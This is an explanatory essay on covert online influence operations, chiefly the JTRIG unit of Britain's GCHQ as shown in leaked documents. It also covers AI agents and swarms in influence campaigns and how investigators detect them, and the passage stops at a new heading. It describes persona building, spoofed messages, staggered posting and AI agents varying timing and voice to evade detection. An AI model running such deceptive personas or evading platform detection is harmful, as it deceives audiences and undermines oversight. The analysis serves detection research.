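# Covert Online Influence by Intelligence Units and by AI Agents: the JTRIG Record and What Detection Must Catch

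## What covert influence operations are

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments and political parties run such operations, as do private firms that sell them as a service. Much of the work happens online, where an operator can open an account under any name, and AI systems now do some of it. Leaks in the 2010s made public an unusually detailed internal record of one government operator, JTRIG, a unit of the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

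The companies that look for covert influence operations define them slightly differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines them in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, uses a wider definition in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes attempts to influence single individuals and treats concealment as typical but not required. The wider definition matters for intelligence agencies because they may care far more about influencing one person than the public.

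Covert influence operations hide their source, unlike open propaganda, advertising and activism. When a state broadcaster argues for its government's war under its own logo, viewers can discount the propaganda accordingly. Advertisers normally want the audience to know their name. Activism is harder to distinguish because activists also coordinate. A campaign group may give five hundred members the same text to post on Monday morning, which from outside looks a lot like a network of fake accounts. But the members are real people who hold the opinion, and the group does not hide its role.

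An influence operation is covert if it hides its origins, whether or not its content is true. Carnegie's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* separately judges the transparency of an operation's origins, the quality of its content and what it calls on people to do. Only the first bears on whether an operation is covert. OpenAI has described a China-linked operation that amplified American worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centres. Residents who raised the same worries under their own names were not acting covertly, even where the wording was identical.

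Some cases are hard to classify. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg" propaganda, in which real influencers or activists pick up, edit and repost AI-written material that a campaign supplies. They may well agree with the text, but the supplier's part is still covert because the audience cannot see the supplier.

### Personas, impersonation, false flags and false fronts

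Operators hide in several distinct ways. Suppose a foreign ministry wants a port town to vote against a new bridge.

The ministry's operator might invent Marta, a retired ferry pilot who complains about the bridge in the town's Facebook group. Marta is a persona, or alias, an invented online identity presented as a real, independent person. Or the operator might write to local reporters from an address that looks like the mayor's and tell them that the cost has doubled. This is impersonation, posing as a particular real person or institution. The operator could also deface the anti-bridge campaign's website and sign the damage with the name of a pro-bridge group. This is a false flag, an act staged to look like the work of another party. The ministry could also pay for an "Institute for Harbour Heritage" that publishes a gloomy study of the bridge. The institute is a false front, an organisation,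 outlet or byline created or borrowed to hide a sponsor.

An operation can use all of these devices at once, and Marta may well also be the institute's research fellow. The distinctions still matter because each device fails differently. The real mayor can deny having sent the email, but Marta is invented, so there is no real person to object. An institute needs a website and probably a bank account, so it leaves records. A false flag works until somebody doubts that the obvious culprit is responsible.

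### GCHQ, JTRIG and the Snowden leak

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts and analyses communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large archive of secret documents from both countries. NBC News used them in February 2014 to reveal a GCHQ unit called the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, or JTRIG, according to Powerbase's wiki entry *Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group*. Later that month the American news site The Intercept (2014) published a JTRIG training presentation, and in July it published the unit's catalogue of tools. The fullest account, *Behavioural Science Support for JTRIG’s Effects and Online HUMINT Operations* (Dhami, 2011), came out in June 2015. For this top-secret study, Mandeep Dhami of the British defence laboratory Dstl interviewed 29 people,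 22 of them JTRIG staff, and put the unit's size at about 120.

These papers provide different kinds of evidence. The catalogue advertised JTRIG's capabilities to colleagues and included some tools still in development, while Dhami recorded what staff said they had done. GCHQ did not answer The Intercept's questions about particular practices, replying that it does not comment on intelligence matters and that its work follows a strict legal and policy framework under rigorous oversight. The material is also old. GCHQ staff last edited the catalogue in July 2012, years before language models could keep up a conversation.

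An effects operation is GCHQ's term for online action meant to make something happen rather than to collect information. The category is broader than influence, since it includes knocking a website offline, which need not change anybody's mind. Online HUMINT (human intelligence) is gathering intelligence by befriending people online under a false identity. In Dhami's description, an operator sets up an alias with a Facebook page and membership of the right forums, then befriends the target or waits for the target to make the approach. The operator may draw on intercepted communications when writing as the alias. The aim may be to learn something, or to bring the target into contact with SIS (MI6), Britain's foreign intelligence service. One alias can therefore be used both to collect information and to make something happen, so the two kinds of operation are less separate in practice than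 their names suggest.

The papers' terms do not always match the definitions above. The Intercept describes JTRIG's "false flag operations" as posting material online and falsely attributing it to someone else, which would also cover many cases of impersonation.

### From fake accounts to AI swarms

Social media companies define the same activity by how accounts behave. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or that they are connected. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has changed the definition over time. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The current policy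 has dropped a separate category for operations attributable to a government, but keeps one for operators based in a different country from their audience. Meta applies the rule whatever the content or ideology, so accurate posts can also break it. The rule covers only accounts, pages and groups on Meta's own services, so it does not cover a spoof email to a reporter.

Covert influence operations can use AI in several ways. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes new text on request. It can write fifty comments against the bridge in fifty different voices, but a person still has to open the accounts and post them. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or accounts so that it can take a series of actions with little supervision. An agent could post the comments, read the replies and answer them. A developer that hosts its own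 model can watch for misuse, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't see how it is used.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) presented AI swarms as an emerging threat, and the 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues defined them in terms an investigator could check. Under that definition, a swarm is several AI agents organised around one campaign objective. The agents keep an identity, a memory or a role over time, and they change what they do as users, platforms or events respond. They also divide tasks among themselves and revise tactics with less human direction than older operations needed. Each of these properties comes in degrees. Volume is not one of them, so a flood of AI-written political posts is not in itself a swarm. Neither is a set of accounts that reposts central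 messages on a timetable, or a team of people who each use a chatbot to run several accounts.

It is unsettled whether anyone has run a real swarm of AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues see no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times investigation from September 2026, reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to release thousands of autonomous bots on social media. Both can be right, because thousands of autonomous bots form a swarm only if they also adapt and divide the work among themselves.

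Detection is difficult because each message from such a system may look ordinary. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026), a simulator of influence campaigns that has run with up to 100,000 agents, is built on the premise that nobody can identify these campaigns from isolated messages. An analyst has to follow the whole cycle of planning, posting, exposure and adjustment. The simulator also records shifts in belief, but its audiences are simulated, so these shifts are weak evidence of how real audiences would respond.

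### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to assess how serious an operation was. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the analysis firm Graphika, published it in *The Breakout Scale* through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

| Category | What puts an operation there |
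|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

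The scale is useful because outsiders can apply it quickly, using evidence that anyone can check. Nimmo designed it for researchers who have no reliable information about what an operation was trying to achieve. Raters still have to use judgement. Anthropic assigned Category Three to a fabricated-news operation in Bangladesh because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it reported no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's wording, that looks closer to Category Two. A one-category difference between two companies' cases therefore probably does not mean much.

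The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. Brookings has presented this as an advantage because analysts do not have to measure changes in behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) treats it as the central gap. It defines influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, and considers platform metrics useful only as steps towards estimating that change. EU DisinfoLab, comparing six frameworks for assessing impact, similarly distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from digital traces such as reach, from effective impact, which often takes research on human subjects to establish. Category Six comes closest to effective impact, though an operation can also enter it simply by calling for violence. Whether influence operations persuade people is still an open question.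 DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but doubts whether they move public opinion.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but fails for those that work by building relationships or settling into a community. Online HUMINT is the extreme case. An operation that uses an alias to befriend one man and talk him into a meeting can achieve everything its operator wanted, yet it would hardly register on the scale.

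### Three claims about JTRIG and AI

For JTRIG's papers to be a good guide to campaigns run with AI, three things would have to be true.

JTRIG's methods would have to recur in those campaigns. This claim is nearly trivial if it means only that both use fake accounts, because anyone who wants to persuade strangers anonymously will end up inventing people. It is more informative if it covers specific methods, such as using aliases to vouch for other aliases or slowly befriending a chosen target. Even a close match would show only that operators face similar problems, not that anyone had copied GCHQ.

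The limits JTRIG worked under would still have to apply. Some were limits on labour, as staff told Dhami that it was hard to maintain more than two or three convincing aliases. Others were legal, since every effects operation needed approval from a group that included legal advisers. Easily produced machine-written text plainly affects the labour limits. It doesn't change the legal limits on a government agency, and a private firm selling fake accounts never needed GCHQ's approval.

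The traces that such units left would also have to keep exposing their successors. Schroeder and colleagues note that platforms can look for uniform posting rhythms, duplicated content and shared metadata, but they expect agents to be able to vary timing, voice and framing. That would make the rhythm and wording less uniform, but would not by itself hide a shared server or a common source of funding. The evidence on this claim is biased, however, because the public knows only about operations that somebody caught or leaked. JTRIG itself became known through Snowden's documents, and nobody can count the operations that left no usable trace.

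## What the leaked documents show about JTRIG

The best evidence about JTRIG is a report Dhami finished in March 2011 on how psychology could help the unit work better. Her interviews lasted about an hour each and included seven people from outside JTRIG, among them a legal adviser, a linguist and two chairs of the groups that approve operations. Staff discussing their training needs with a colleague had little reason to hide failures, so their accounts of what went wrong are probably the most reliable. The successes they reported are less certain because Dhami describes no check of anyone's account against operational files.

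Much of Dhami's report covers things JTRIG was not yet doing. One chapter records what staff told her, and the next reviews social psychology and suggests how JTRIG could use it. The passages on encouraging obedience and conformity, which The Intercept highlighted when it published the report, come from the review. Dhami noticed that staff already used some of the psychology she reviewed. They copied the look of popular YouTube videos and Facebook profiles. They also gave useful information to extremists, hackers and online criminals, which she classed as reciprocity, the pull people feel to return a favour. But she presented most of the psychology as training that staff still needed.

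### Staff, teams and targets

JTRIG's roughly 120 staff worked in three operational groups and two support groups. One operational group, Rest of the World, had separate teams for Iran, other foreign targets, serious crime, cybercrime, network defence, and hostile websites and state cyberattacks. Another handled counter-terrorism, and the third supported military operations, mainly around Afghanistan and Pakistan. Some teams mostly took on tasks from other bodies, such as SIS or the Serious Organised Crime Agency, and these bodies had to state the outcome they wanted. The counter-terrorism and cybercrime teams mostly looked for targets themselves.

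JTRIG's work was a small part of what GCHQ did. GCHQ's *Full Spectrum Cyber Effects* (2014), a slide presentation, puts effects at 5% of the agency's operations, though it also calls them a major part of its business. That 5% covered both JTRIG and the teams that break into computers.

The teams' aims varied a lot. Those working on Iran aimed to discredit its leadership and nuclear programme, and to delay its purchases of nuclear materials. Those working on Zimbabwe sought regime change by discrediting the government. The serious crime team tried to disrupt front companies and to spread distrust between them and their customers. Counter-terrorism staff wanted to discredit extremist websites and individuals and to monitor Irish republican dissidents. They also wanted to host extremist sites themselves, which would let GCHQ collect the communications passing through.

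These are aims, and Dhami does not report whether any team achieved them. A second document covers only one of the foreign cases, in which JTRIG hoped to use online HUMINT to prevent Argentina from taking over the Falkland Islands. According to *GCHQ Summaries*, the researcher Parsons's annotated list of the leaked papers, a JTRIG update from August 2009 described plans to launch Operation Quito soon. The operation was to support the Foreign Office's goals on Argentina and the islands, and its planners expected it to be large and long-running. JTRIG had a plan in 2009 and a current aim in 2011, but neither document shows what its operators posted or whom they reached.

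The English Defence League, a far-right protest movement, is the best-known domestic target. The cybercrime team aimed to monitor such groups through online HUMINT. Dhami does not mention any aim of discrediting or disrupting them, as there was with the fraudsters and the Iranian leadership, although someone who joins a group's discussions under an alias is almost bound to influence them a little.

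The Intercept argued that this work was hard to reconcile with official justifications, which focused on foreign intelligence and counter-terrorism. JTRIG's partners included the Metropolitan Police, the tax authority and a police unit that monitored protest. The Intercept also published a 2009 memo on what GCHQ called its first effects operation against serious crime, which targeted a website that identified police informants and people in witness protection. The memo is evidence of an actual operation, though few people would object to the target.

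### Aliases, spoof messages and befriended targets

Dhami lists fourteen methods that staff said they had already used in effects operations. They reported publishing magazines and books containing false information, setting up fake trading sites that might take a customer's money and send worthless goods, taking over websites, and blocking phone and computer service. The list also includes the much milder methods of giving people access to uncensored material and asking web hosts to remove content. Dhami does not connect the methods to named operations or results, so the list can't show how often staff used any of them or how well they worked.

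Two of the fourteen methods used aliases to support either a message, such as a YouTube video or a blog post, or other aliases. Dhami does not describe a single operation from start to finish, but her account of who did what makes the likely order of steps fairly clear. Analysts in GCHQ's Intelligence Production Teams, who managed the operations, chose the message. Linguists helped write it and suggested where to post it. JTRIG then put it online, and aliases supported it.

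Aliases can support another alias's message or make the alias itself seem real. If a second alias agrees with Marta, the invented ferry pilot who complains about the bridge, her opinion looks more common. If a third claims to remember her from the harbour, Marta herself looks real, which can make her more believable when she writes about something else. Supporting an alias this way also creates a weakness, because accounts that vouch for each other have to do so where other people can see. Dhami doesn't say how many aliases JTRIG used in this way.

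Staff also sent spoof emails and text messages, either from an invented person or in imitation of a real one. Only the imitation is impersonation in the sense used here. It takes fewer steps than building up a persona because the operator uses the reputation of someone the recipient already trusts. The operator makes the message appear to come from that person and relies on the recipient to act before checking. But one phone call between the two people can end the deception. According to Dhami's interviewees, the purposes ranged from discrediting somebody to causing delay.

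Befriending a target was slower. Once in contact with the target through an alias, the operator could draw on intercepted communications, reports from SIS officers on the ground, and observation of the target's behaviour online. An ordinary confidence trickster can rely only on observation. Even so, linguists told Dhami they had to guess how to approach people they could not see and how to read their reactions.

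Staff suggested judging whether a friendship was working by how often the target started a conversation, whether the information was useful, and whether the target turned up to meet SIS. The unit won people over with useful information, and one risk staff listed was aiding and abetting, or giving cybercriminals new ideas.

Some of the staff had carried out operations of this kind. GCHQ's *Hacktivism* (2012), a leaked presentation on such operations, reproduces logs of undercover agents talking to members of Anonymous and LulzSec, two groups of politically minded hackers, and explains how JTRIG uncovered the members' identities. It is stronger evidence than most of the leak because it includes the conversations themselves. However, it shows agents using aliases to identify people and contains little about changing anyone's opinions.

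### Invented culprits and false flags

Paragraph 2.10 of Dhami's report, on managing blame, describes two dangers that staff saw after an operation. The target might correctly conclude that GCHQ was responsible, or might wrongly blame another state, group or person. A wrong guess could turn the target against a bystander, and staff counted damage to relations between the target's country and the country it blamed among the possible harms of an operation.

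To reduce these risks, staff suggested creating a spoof persona or group that openly claims responsibility for the "attack". The target then has a culprit and less reason to keep looking, and no real party takes the blame. Dhami writes that staff could do this, but doesn't say that anyone had. The idea is still useful to investigators, because a claim of responsibility from a previously unknown group is weak evidence of who carried out an attack.

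A false flag more often blames a real person or group. JTRIG's training slides, *The Art of Deception*, include a page headed as an operational playbook for disruption, which lists seven types of operation: infiltration, ruse, set piece, false flag, false rescue, disruption and sting. The page gives no definitions or examples, so on its own it shows only that JTRIG taught false flags as a category. NBC News' *Snowden Docs British Spies Used Sex and Dirty Tricks* reported that British agents did carry out online actions designed to look like the work of Britain's adversaries. NBC did not describe a particular case in that passage, and GCHQ would not tell The Intercept whether it ran such operations.

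Infiltration is better documented, thanks to the hacktivist logs. One of the training slides also describes how an infiltrator might understand a group, as held together by shared ideology and common beliefs and pulled apart by personal power, competition, ideological differences and existing splits. The slide's heading refers to exploiting these "fracture points", which suggests making a group's own quarrels worse rather than inventing new ones. Such a campaign would be hard to tell from ordinary infighting. The slides don't show that JTRIG broke up a group in this way.

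Much of the rest is about how people are fooled. JTRIG wanted to build "Cyber Magicians", and the slides borrow from stage magic, such as the idea that people look where they expect something interesting to happen. One page lists ten principles of influence, including flattery, distraction, reciprocity and following the herd. These are teaching materials, and they don't show what operators did.

The slides are undated, but they set a goal of fully training more than 150 people by early 2013. A reduced version of the training was meant for over 500 GCHQ analysts. The accreditation programme behind the slides began in September 2011, six months after Dhami found staff mostly teaching themselves on the job and recommended formal training. GCHQ may have been following her advice or may have planned the courses anyway. Either way, her description of a largely self-taught unit was probably becoming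 outdated by 2012.

### Discrediting people and companies

NBC News' *The Snowden Files* reproduces slides that JTRIG prepared for a spy conference in 2012, together with the presenter's notes. The notes are useful because they sometimes distinguish what the unit had done from what it was offering to do. But they are also a sales pitch to other analysts, titled "The art of the possible", so their claims of success deserve some skepticism.

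One slide gives four ways to discredit a target, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- Writing a blog in the name of one of the target's supposed victims has the clearest evidence of use. The presenter's notes say that it had worked on several operations, including one against serious crime and others concerning Iran.
- A honey trap meant luring somebody to a website or a physical place to meet "a friendly face". The notes call it very successful when it works, which implies experience but gives no case.
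- Changing the target's photographs on social networks comes with a remark about taking paranoia to a new level. The notes mention no operation.
- Emailing or texting the target's colleagues, neighbours and friends comes with notes on infiltration and on gaining credibility with online groups. That suggests use, though for a purpose rather different from the one on the slide.

The fake victim's blog shows that a persona can be hard to distinguish from impersonation. The blog is the work of a persona if the operator invents the victim, but it is impersonation if the operator uses the name of someone the target really harmed, who could then disown it. The slide could describe either. The accusation could also be true in substance, especially against a real fraudster, but readers would still be wrong about who was making it.

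One slide proposes leaking companies' confidential information through blogs, posting negative material about them on forums and ruining their business relationships. According to the notes, operators could use public information or intelligence that GCHQ had cleared for release, so JTRIG needed to lie only about where the information came from. The notes describe a general method and give no example of a company that JTRIG damaged.

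Another slide suggests getting someone to believe planted "secret" information by leaving it on a computer that GCHQ has already compromised or passing it through an online agent. The notes include a vague claim that JTRIG had used online aliases "to good effect" here. They are more specific about phones. In Afghanistan, JTRIG sent targets a text message every ten seconds or so, and the presenter credited this kind of work with significantly disrupting Taliban operations. This effects operation involved little persuasion, because constant messages make a phone unusable regardless of their content.

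### The tool catalogue

The leaked catalogue is a page from GCHQ's internal wiki where JTRIG described its software to colleagues. JTRIG told them that most tools were tested and reliable, but warned that anyone who promised an experimental one to outsiders could end up looking stupid. It added that legal restrictions might rule out other tools. Colleagues could request an effects tool labelled "ready to fire", but the label does not show that anyone had used it.

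| Tool | Stated purpose | Stated status |
|---|---|---|
| UNDERPASS | Change the outcome of online polls | In development |
| SLIPSTREAM | Inflate page views | Ready to fire |
| GATEWAY | Increase traffic to a website | Ready to fire |
| BOMB BAY | Raise a website's hits and rankings | In development |
| GESTATOR | Amplify a message, usually a video, on sites such as YouTube | None given |
| BADGER | Send mass email for an information campaign | Ready to fire |
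| BURLESQUE | Send spoofed text messages | Ready to fire |
| CHANGELING | Send email from any spoofed address | None given |
| CLEAN SWEEP | Masquerade Facebook wall posts | Ready to fire, if intercepts were available |
| BIRDSONG | Post Twitter updates automatically | Decommissioned, replaced by SYLVESTER |
| SYLVESTER | Automate interaction and manage aliases on social networks | In development |

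The catalogue's status column lists the tool for manipulating online polls as still in development, although The Intercept opened its report on the catalogue by describing it as a capability GCHQ had developed. The report mentioned only further down that some of the tactics were unfinished. The tool for inflating page views was available, and the one for amplifying videos may have been. The entries for spoof texts and emails are consistent with what Dhami's interviewees said they had done. There is no such support for CLEAN SWEEP, which the catalogue describes as working "for individuals or entire countries" without explaining how.

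SYLVESTER is the catalogue entry closest to automated personas. Its description is only a few words long and could refer to anything from a program that holds conversations to a dashboard for managing an operator's accounts. A dashboard seems much more likely for 2012. JTRIG had already retired BIRDSONG in favour of SYLVESTER, which was still unfinished. Another tool, FUSEWIRE, monitored discussion forums around the clock and let operators stagger their posts. Staggering would make planned posts look less coordinated, but the catalogue doesn't give a reason for the feature or list the tool's status.

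Some entries describe services or groups rather than programs. CONDUIT was a database of identifiers for people working online for the intelligence agencies, either under an alias or in their own names. Staff told Dhami that agencies sometimes interfered with each other's operations, and CONDUIT would have helped with that problem. NIGHTCRAWLER was a "public online group against dodgy websites", which sounds like a false front, though the entry contains no further description. DEADPOOL was a link-shortening service that outsiders later tied to the public site lurl.me.

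### What limited the operators

JTRIG's staff spent much of their time on the problems of maintaining false identities. They told Dhami that each of them could maintain only about two or three convincing aliases. The limit was tightest in online HUMINT, where staff had to remember the details of a friendship conducted under the alias. At three aliases each, the unit's 120 staff would have had 360, but the true figure must have been far lower because many of them wrote software, handled administration or did other work. The limit applies mainly to aliases that had to hold a conversation, since accounts that only applauded a video would have been easier to maintain.

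Language made convincing aliases harder to maintain. JTRIG had some Arabic speakers but otherwise borrowed linguists from the rest of GCHQ, and it was short of Russian, Arabic and Pashto advisers. Operators struggled to write like someone of an alias's supposed age, class or culture. If they did not speak the target's language, they could not use instant messaging, because a linguist had no time to revise each line. An online friend who writes long messages but never chats begins to look suspicious, as does one who lives nearby but never agrees to meet.

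The aliases also lacked photographs. Dhami does not explain the shortage, but a persona needs pictures that match one another and that nobody can trace to a real person. When an operator was away on holiday, a colleague had to read through records of the alias's past conversations before taking it over. This took a long time, and the records did not highlight habits such as the way the alias used grammar. In one case, a departing operator let his successor shadow him before handing over. Staff also complained that office noise distracted them while they were talking to targets.

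JTRIG staff also had little idea how well their operations worked. Dhami found little routine, formal measurement of success. Staff could suggest things to count, including video views, the number of friends an alias had, the money customers spent on a fake trading site, and arrests. She noted that some of these were only indirect signs that an operation had met its aim, and that staff had given little thought to how long effects lasted. It is easy to confirm that a website has been taken down, but much harder to tell whether a JTRIG video made Iranians distrust their leaders, even if the agency can intercept their conversations afterwards.

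JTRIG's own slides from the following year don't show how to measure results either. One page published by NBC News is about measuring the impact of effects operations, but it only describes two ways to run them. One is to cause as much disruption as possible in a short time, and the other is to work more subtly so that targets are less likely to notice. The leak is therefore poor evidence that JTRIG changed anyone's mind, although it is good evidence of what the unit tried.

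### Approval and the dispute over legality

Every effects operation needed approval from an Operational Management Group, which Dhami describes as a panel of analysts, JTRIG staff, policy officials and legal advisers. The operation's leader had to submit its aim, target, techniques, legal position and risks, including the risk that somebody would trace it to Britain. The analysts on a panel came from the same teams that helped plan operations.

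Legal advisers reviewed each plan in three stages and could have it changed or blocked:

1. They asked whether the operation served one of GCHQ's statutory functions, and whether it was necessary and proportionate.
2. They checked it against British law. If it did not comply, it needed authorisation from the Secretary of State, the responsible minister.
3. They checked it against international law. If it did not comply, they considered whether the Five Eyes partners, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would find that acceptable.

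An operation that failed the test at the second or third stage could still go ahead. This is easier to explain for the second stage, since intelligence law commonly lets a minister authorise what would otherwise be an offence. The third stage is harder to defend as a legal test, because whether allies would mind is a question of diplomacy.

GCHQ's public defence relied on this system. In its February 2014 statement to The Intercept, it called its activities authorised, necessary and proportionate, and named its overseers as the Secretary of State, two independent commissioners and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Dhami's report supports part of this, since the reviews existed and could stop operations. But she found that the panels had no definition of "necessity" or "proportionality", the two terms GCHQ's defence depends most on, and that both were open to subjective interpretation.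 Vague plans made the tests even harder to apply. She does not say how many operations the lawyers or the panels turned down, which would be the best evidence of how strict they were.

GCHQ also claimed that all of its work followed the legal framework, but at least one exception is on record. According to Parsons, a GCHQ team analysed commercial software before February 2008 without the warrant that internal procedure required, and GCHQ obtained the authorisation afterwards. The case did not involve JTRIG, but it is a reason not to treat GCHQ's standard statement as proof of compliance.

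Critics doubted that those overseeing GCHQ knew enough about its work to do so. The Intercept cited Chris Huhne, who sat on Britain's National Security Council until 2012 and said ministers were in "utter ignorance" of GCHQ's largest interception programme. His complaint was about mass surveillance, so it bears only indirectly on JTRIG, but it raises the question of whether a minister who had not heard of that programme would have known about JTRIG's blogs by fake victims.

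Other critics thought that no approval process could justify the methods. Glenn Greenwald objected in The Intercept that JTRIG set out to ruin the reputations of people who had been neither charged nor convicted. Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who studies Anonymous, told him that targeting hacktivists meant targeting citizens for their political beliefs and stifling legitimate dissent. The objection is strong for hacktivists, whose actions were often a form of protest, but much weaker for the website that exposed protected witnesses, because witnesses could have been killed before anyone was convicted. GCHQ could not make that distinction in public because it refused to discuss individual operations.

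Dhami's role in the work was also disputed. In The Intercept's *Psychologist's Work for GCHQ Deception Unit Inflames Debate Among Peers*, Stephen Soldz, a campaigner for ethics in psychology, called her recommendations grossly unethical. Christian Crandall, a social psychologist, saw no evidence of misconduct and thought it a stretch to hold her responsible for what JTRIG did. Dhami replied through lawyers that she had helped GCHQ apply psychology responsibly. In 2011, she had argued that military use of psychology was inevitable and that psychologists who kept their distance would leave its misuse unchecked.

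Dhami's suggestion that JTRIG might need its own code of conduct, because existing professional codes did not entirely fit its work, drew the sharpest disagreement. Peter Smith, a psychologist whose writing she had cited, replied that the unit needed no ethics different from everyone else's. At the time of her interviews, JTRIG had no specific ethical guidelines. Dhami reported that legal compliance was fairly straightforward to judge, policy compliance was harder, and ethical compliance was harder still. Some staff had told her that the amount of deception in their work worried them.

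## How outsiders exposed British and American networks of fake accounts

The leaked papers describe how JTRIG used aliases but identify very few of the accounts. In a July 2016 article in the online magazine Motherboard, security consultant Mustafa Al-Bassam connected one of the unit's tools to Twitter accounts that anyone could still look up. Outsiders learned of American networks from a procurement notice, removals by social media companies and interviews with military officials. Identifying a network's sponsor usually took different evidence from finding its accounts, and was much harder for outsiders.

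### The lurl.me link shortener

Al-Bassam had been one of GCHQ's targets. He co-founded LulzSec, one of the hacking groups that JTRIG infiltrated, and after his arrest in 2011 he noticed that his indictment did not explain how investigators had linked his online name to his real one. *Uncovering British spies' web of sockpuppet social media personas*, a talk he gave in December 2017, contrasted this with the American indictments of fellow hackers, which explained the link at length. In his abstract for CCC, the hacker association that hosted the talk, he wrote that he had found the answer in Snowden's documents, which showed that someone who messaged him in a chat room in 2011 was a GCHQ employee posing as a hacktivist.

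One slide that NBC News published concerned a hacker called p0ke, who had boasted in a chat channel of having contact details for 700 FBI agents. An undercover GCHQ agent privately sent p0ke a link to a BBC article about hacktivists. According to the slide, the link let GCHQ discover p0ke's real name and his Facebook and email accounts. NBC had blacked out the link's address, but GCHQ's agents had operated in public channels, and Al-Bassam and others they had targeted worked out that the link used a shortening service called lurl.me.

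The slide does not explain how a link to a news article identified anyone. Al-Bassam's guess was that the click gave GCHQ p0ke's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Most websites, including Facebook, did not yet encrypt their traffic, so the agency could search what it had intercepted for accounts in use at the same address. Softpedia's *GCHQ's JTRIG team targeted more than hacktivists* (2016), a news report from the day his article came out, describes lurl.me links as leading to sites with malicious code, which GCHQ would not have needed to identify p0ke if Al-Bassam is right. Softpedia also dates the chat to 2010, while the talk dates it to 2011.

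Al-Bassam then matched lurl.me to DEADPOOL, a link-shortening service that JTRIG's tool catalogue lists under "shaping and honeypots". The match is his inference, since no leaked page names the two together. The inference is strong, because an agency that had built its own shortener would have had little reason to trust someone else's with an undercover operation.

JTRIG's mistake was to use the same domain, lurl.me, for years and in several countries. The domain dated from 2009 and went offline in 2013, a few months after Snowden's first leaks. Al-Bassam searched for public posts with lurl.me links and found between 100 and 200, all about politics in the Middle East or Africa and most of them about protests. People use ordinary link shorteners for many other subjects, so this pattern is good evidence that lurl.me was not an ordinary one.

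Most of the links came from accounts with few tweets and no profile picture, which were active for a few months at most. The most active in 2009 was @2009iranfree. It posted 216 tweets, many of them within a week or two, during the protests over Iran's presidential election. A few less active accounts repeated its messages, sometimes slightly reworded. The operators also ran a blog with a single article. They posted what they said was the Iranian president's phone number and warned people inside Iran not to call it. At least one reader replied that the number could not be real.

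Al-Bassam found no public lurl.me links from 2010. They returned in 2011 with the Syrian uprising, mostly from an account called @access4syria. The account was active only in May and June and tweeted only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. British time, Monday to Friday.

The accounts' activity during British office hours is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine to five in Britain was eleven to seven in Damascus, when many Syrians would have been awake and online. An exile with a desk job in London could also have kept those hours. The quiet weekends are stronger evidence, because Syria's weekend is Friday and Saturday. The timing supports Al-Bassam's case when combined with the links, but it would not have been enough on its own.

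The accounts also fit what JTRIG staff had told Dhami about their difficulties. Al-Bassam connected the blank profile pictures to the shortage of photographs, the repeated Arabic text to the shortage of linguists, and the small number of accounts (usually one main account and five or six others) to the difficulty of maintaining aliases. These traits are consistent with JTRIG's involvement, but low-effort spam accounts often share them.

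The weakest part of Al-Bassam's method was inferring from a link that the person who posted it was connected to GCHQ. Softpedia reported that ordinary users quoted and retweeted the links, so some of the posts he found must have come from people with no connection to the agency. The only link he found from 2013, about Kenyan politics, was posted by a research assistant at Human Rights Watch. Al-Bassam did not think this man was a persona, but guessed that GCHQ had sent him the link privately. He concluded that the agency was targeting campaigning organisations as well as protesters. A single tweet is weak evidence for that, since the man could have copied the link from anywhere.

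The most serious allegation concerned proxies, intermediate servers that people use to get around censorship. Both the Iranian and the Syrian accounts recommended particular proxies to protesters. Al-Bassam suspected that they were steering dissidents to MOLTEN-MAGMA, a proxy in JTRIG's catalogue that can log all traffic and intercept encrypted connections. He may be right, but he presented no server records that would settle it, and the proxies could have been largely genuine, since the Iran team's aims included countering censorship.

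Al-Bassam also looked at which other addresses had used the same server as lurl.me. Most were random strings of characters with no archived pages. One, dunesadventures.net, had a crude single page for what looked like a Kenyan travel business, with an apology that its booking system was temporarily offline. He thought the booking system had never existed and the company was a front, but he could not find out what it was for.

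Al-Bassam could show even less about the operations' effect. The main accounts had few followers, and a YouTube video aimed at Syrians had about 300 views. He told his audience that he did not think the operations had worked on a large scale. He thought they might have worked better against individuals, such as p0ke or the people behind two popular Bahraini protest accounts. An account called Freedom4Bahrain addressed its only two tweets to those people. Follower and view counts are a poor measure of success against individuals, because one click from the right person might be enough. Only GCHQ had the click records, so outsiders cannot tell how many protesters followed the links or whether the agency identified any of them.

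The reused domain exposed these accounts, but only to people who knew who owned it. GCHQ's role became clear only because a slide leaked and some of the agency's targets could fill in the part that NBC had blacked out.

### The persona-management contract

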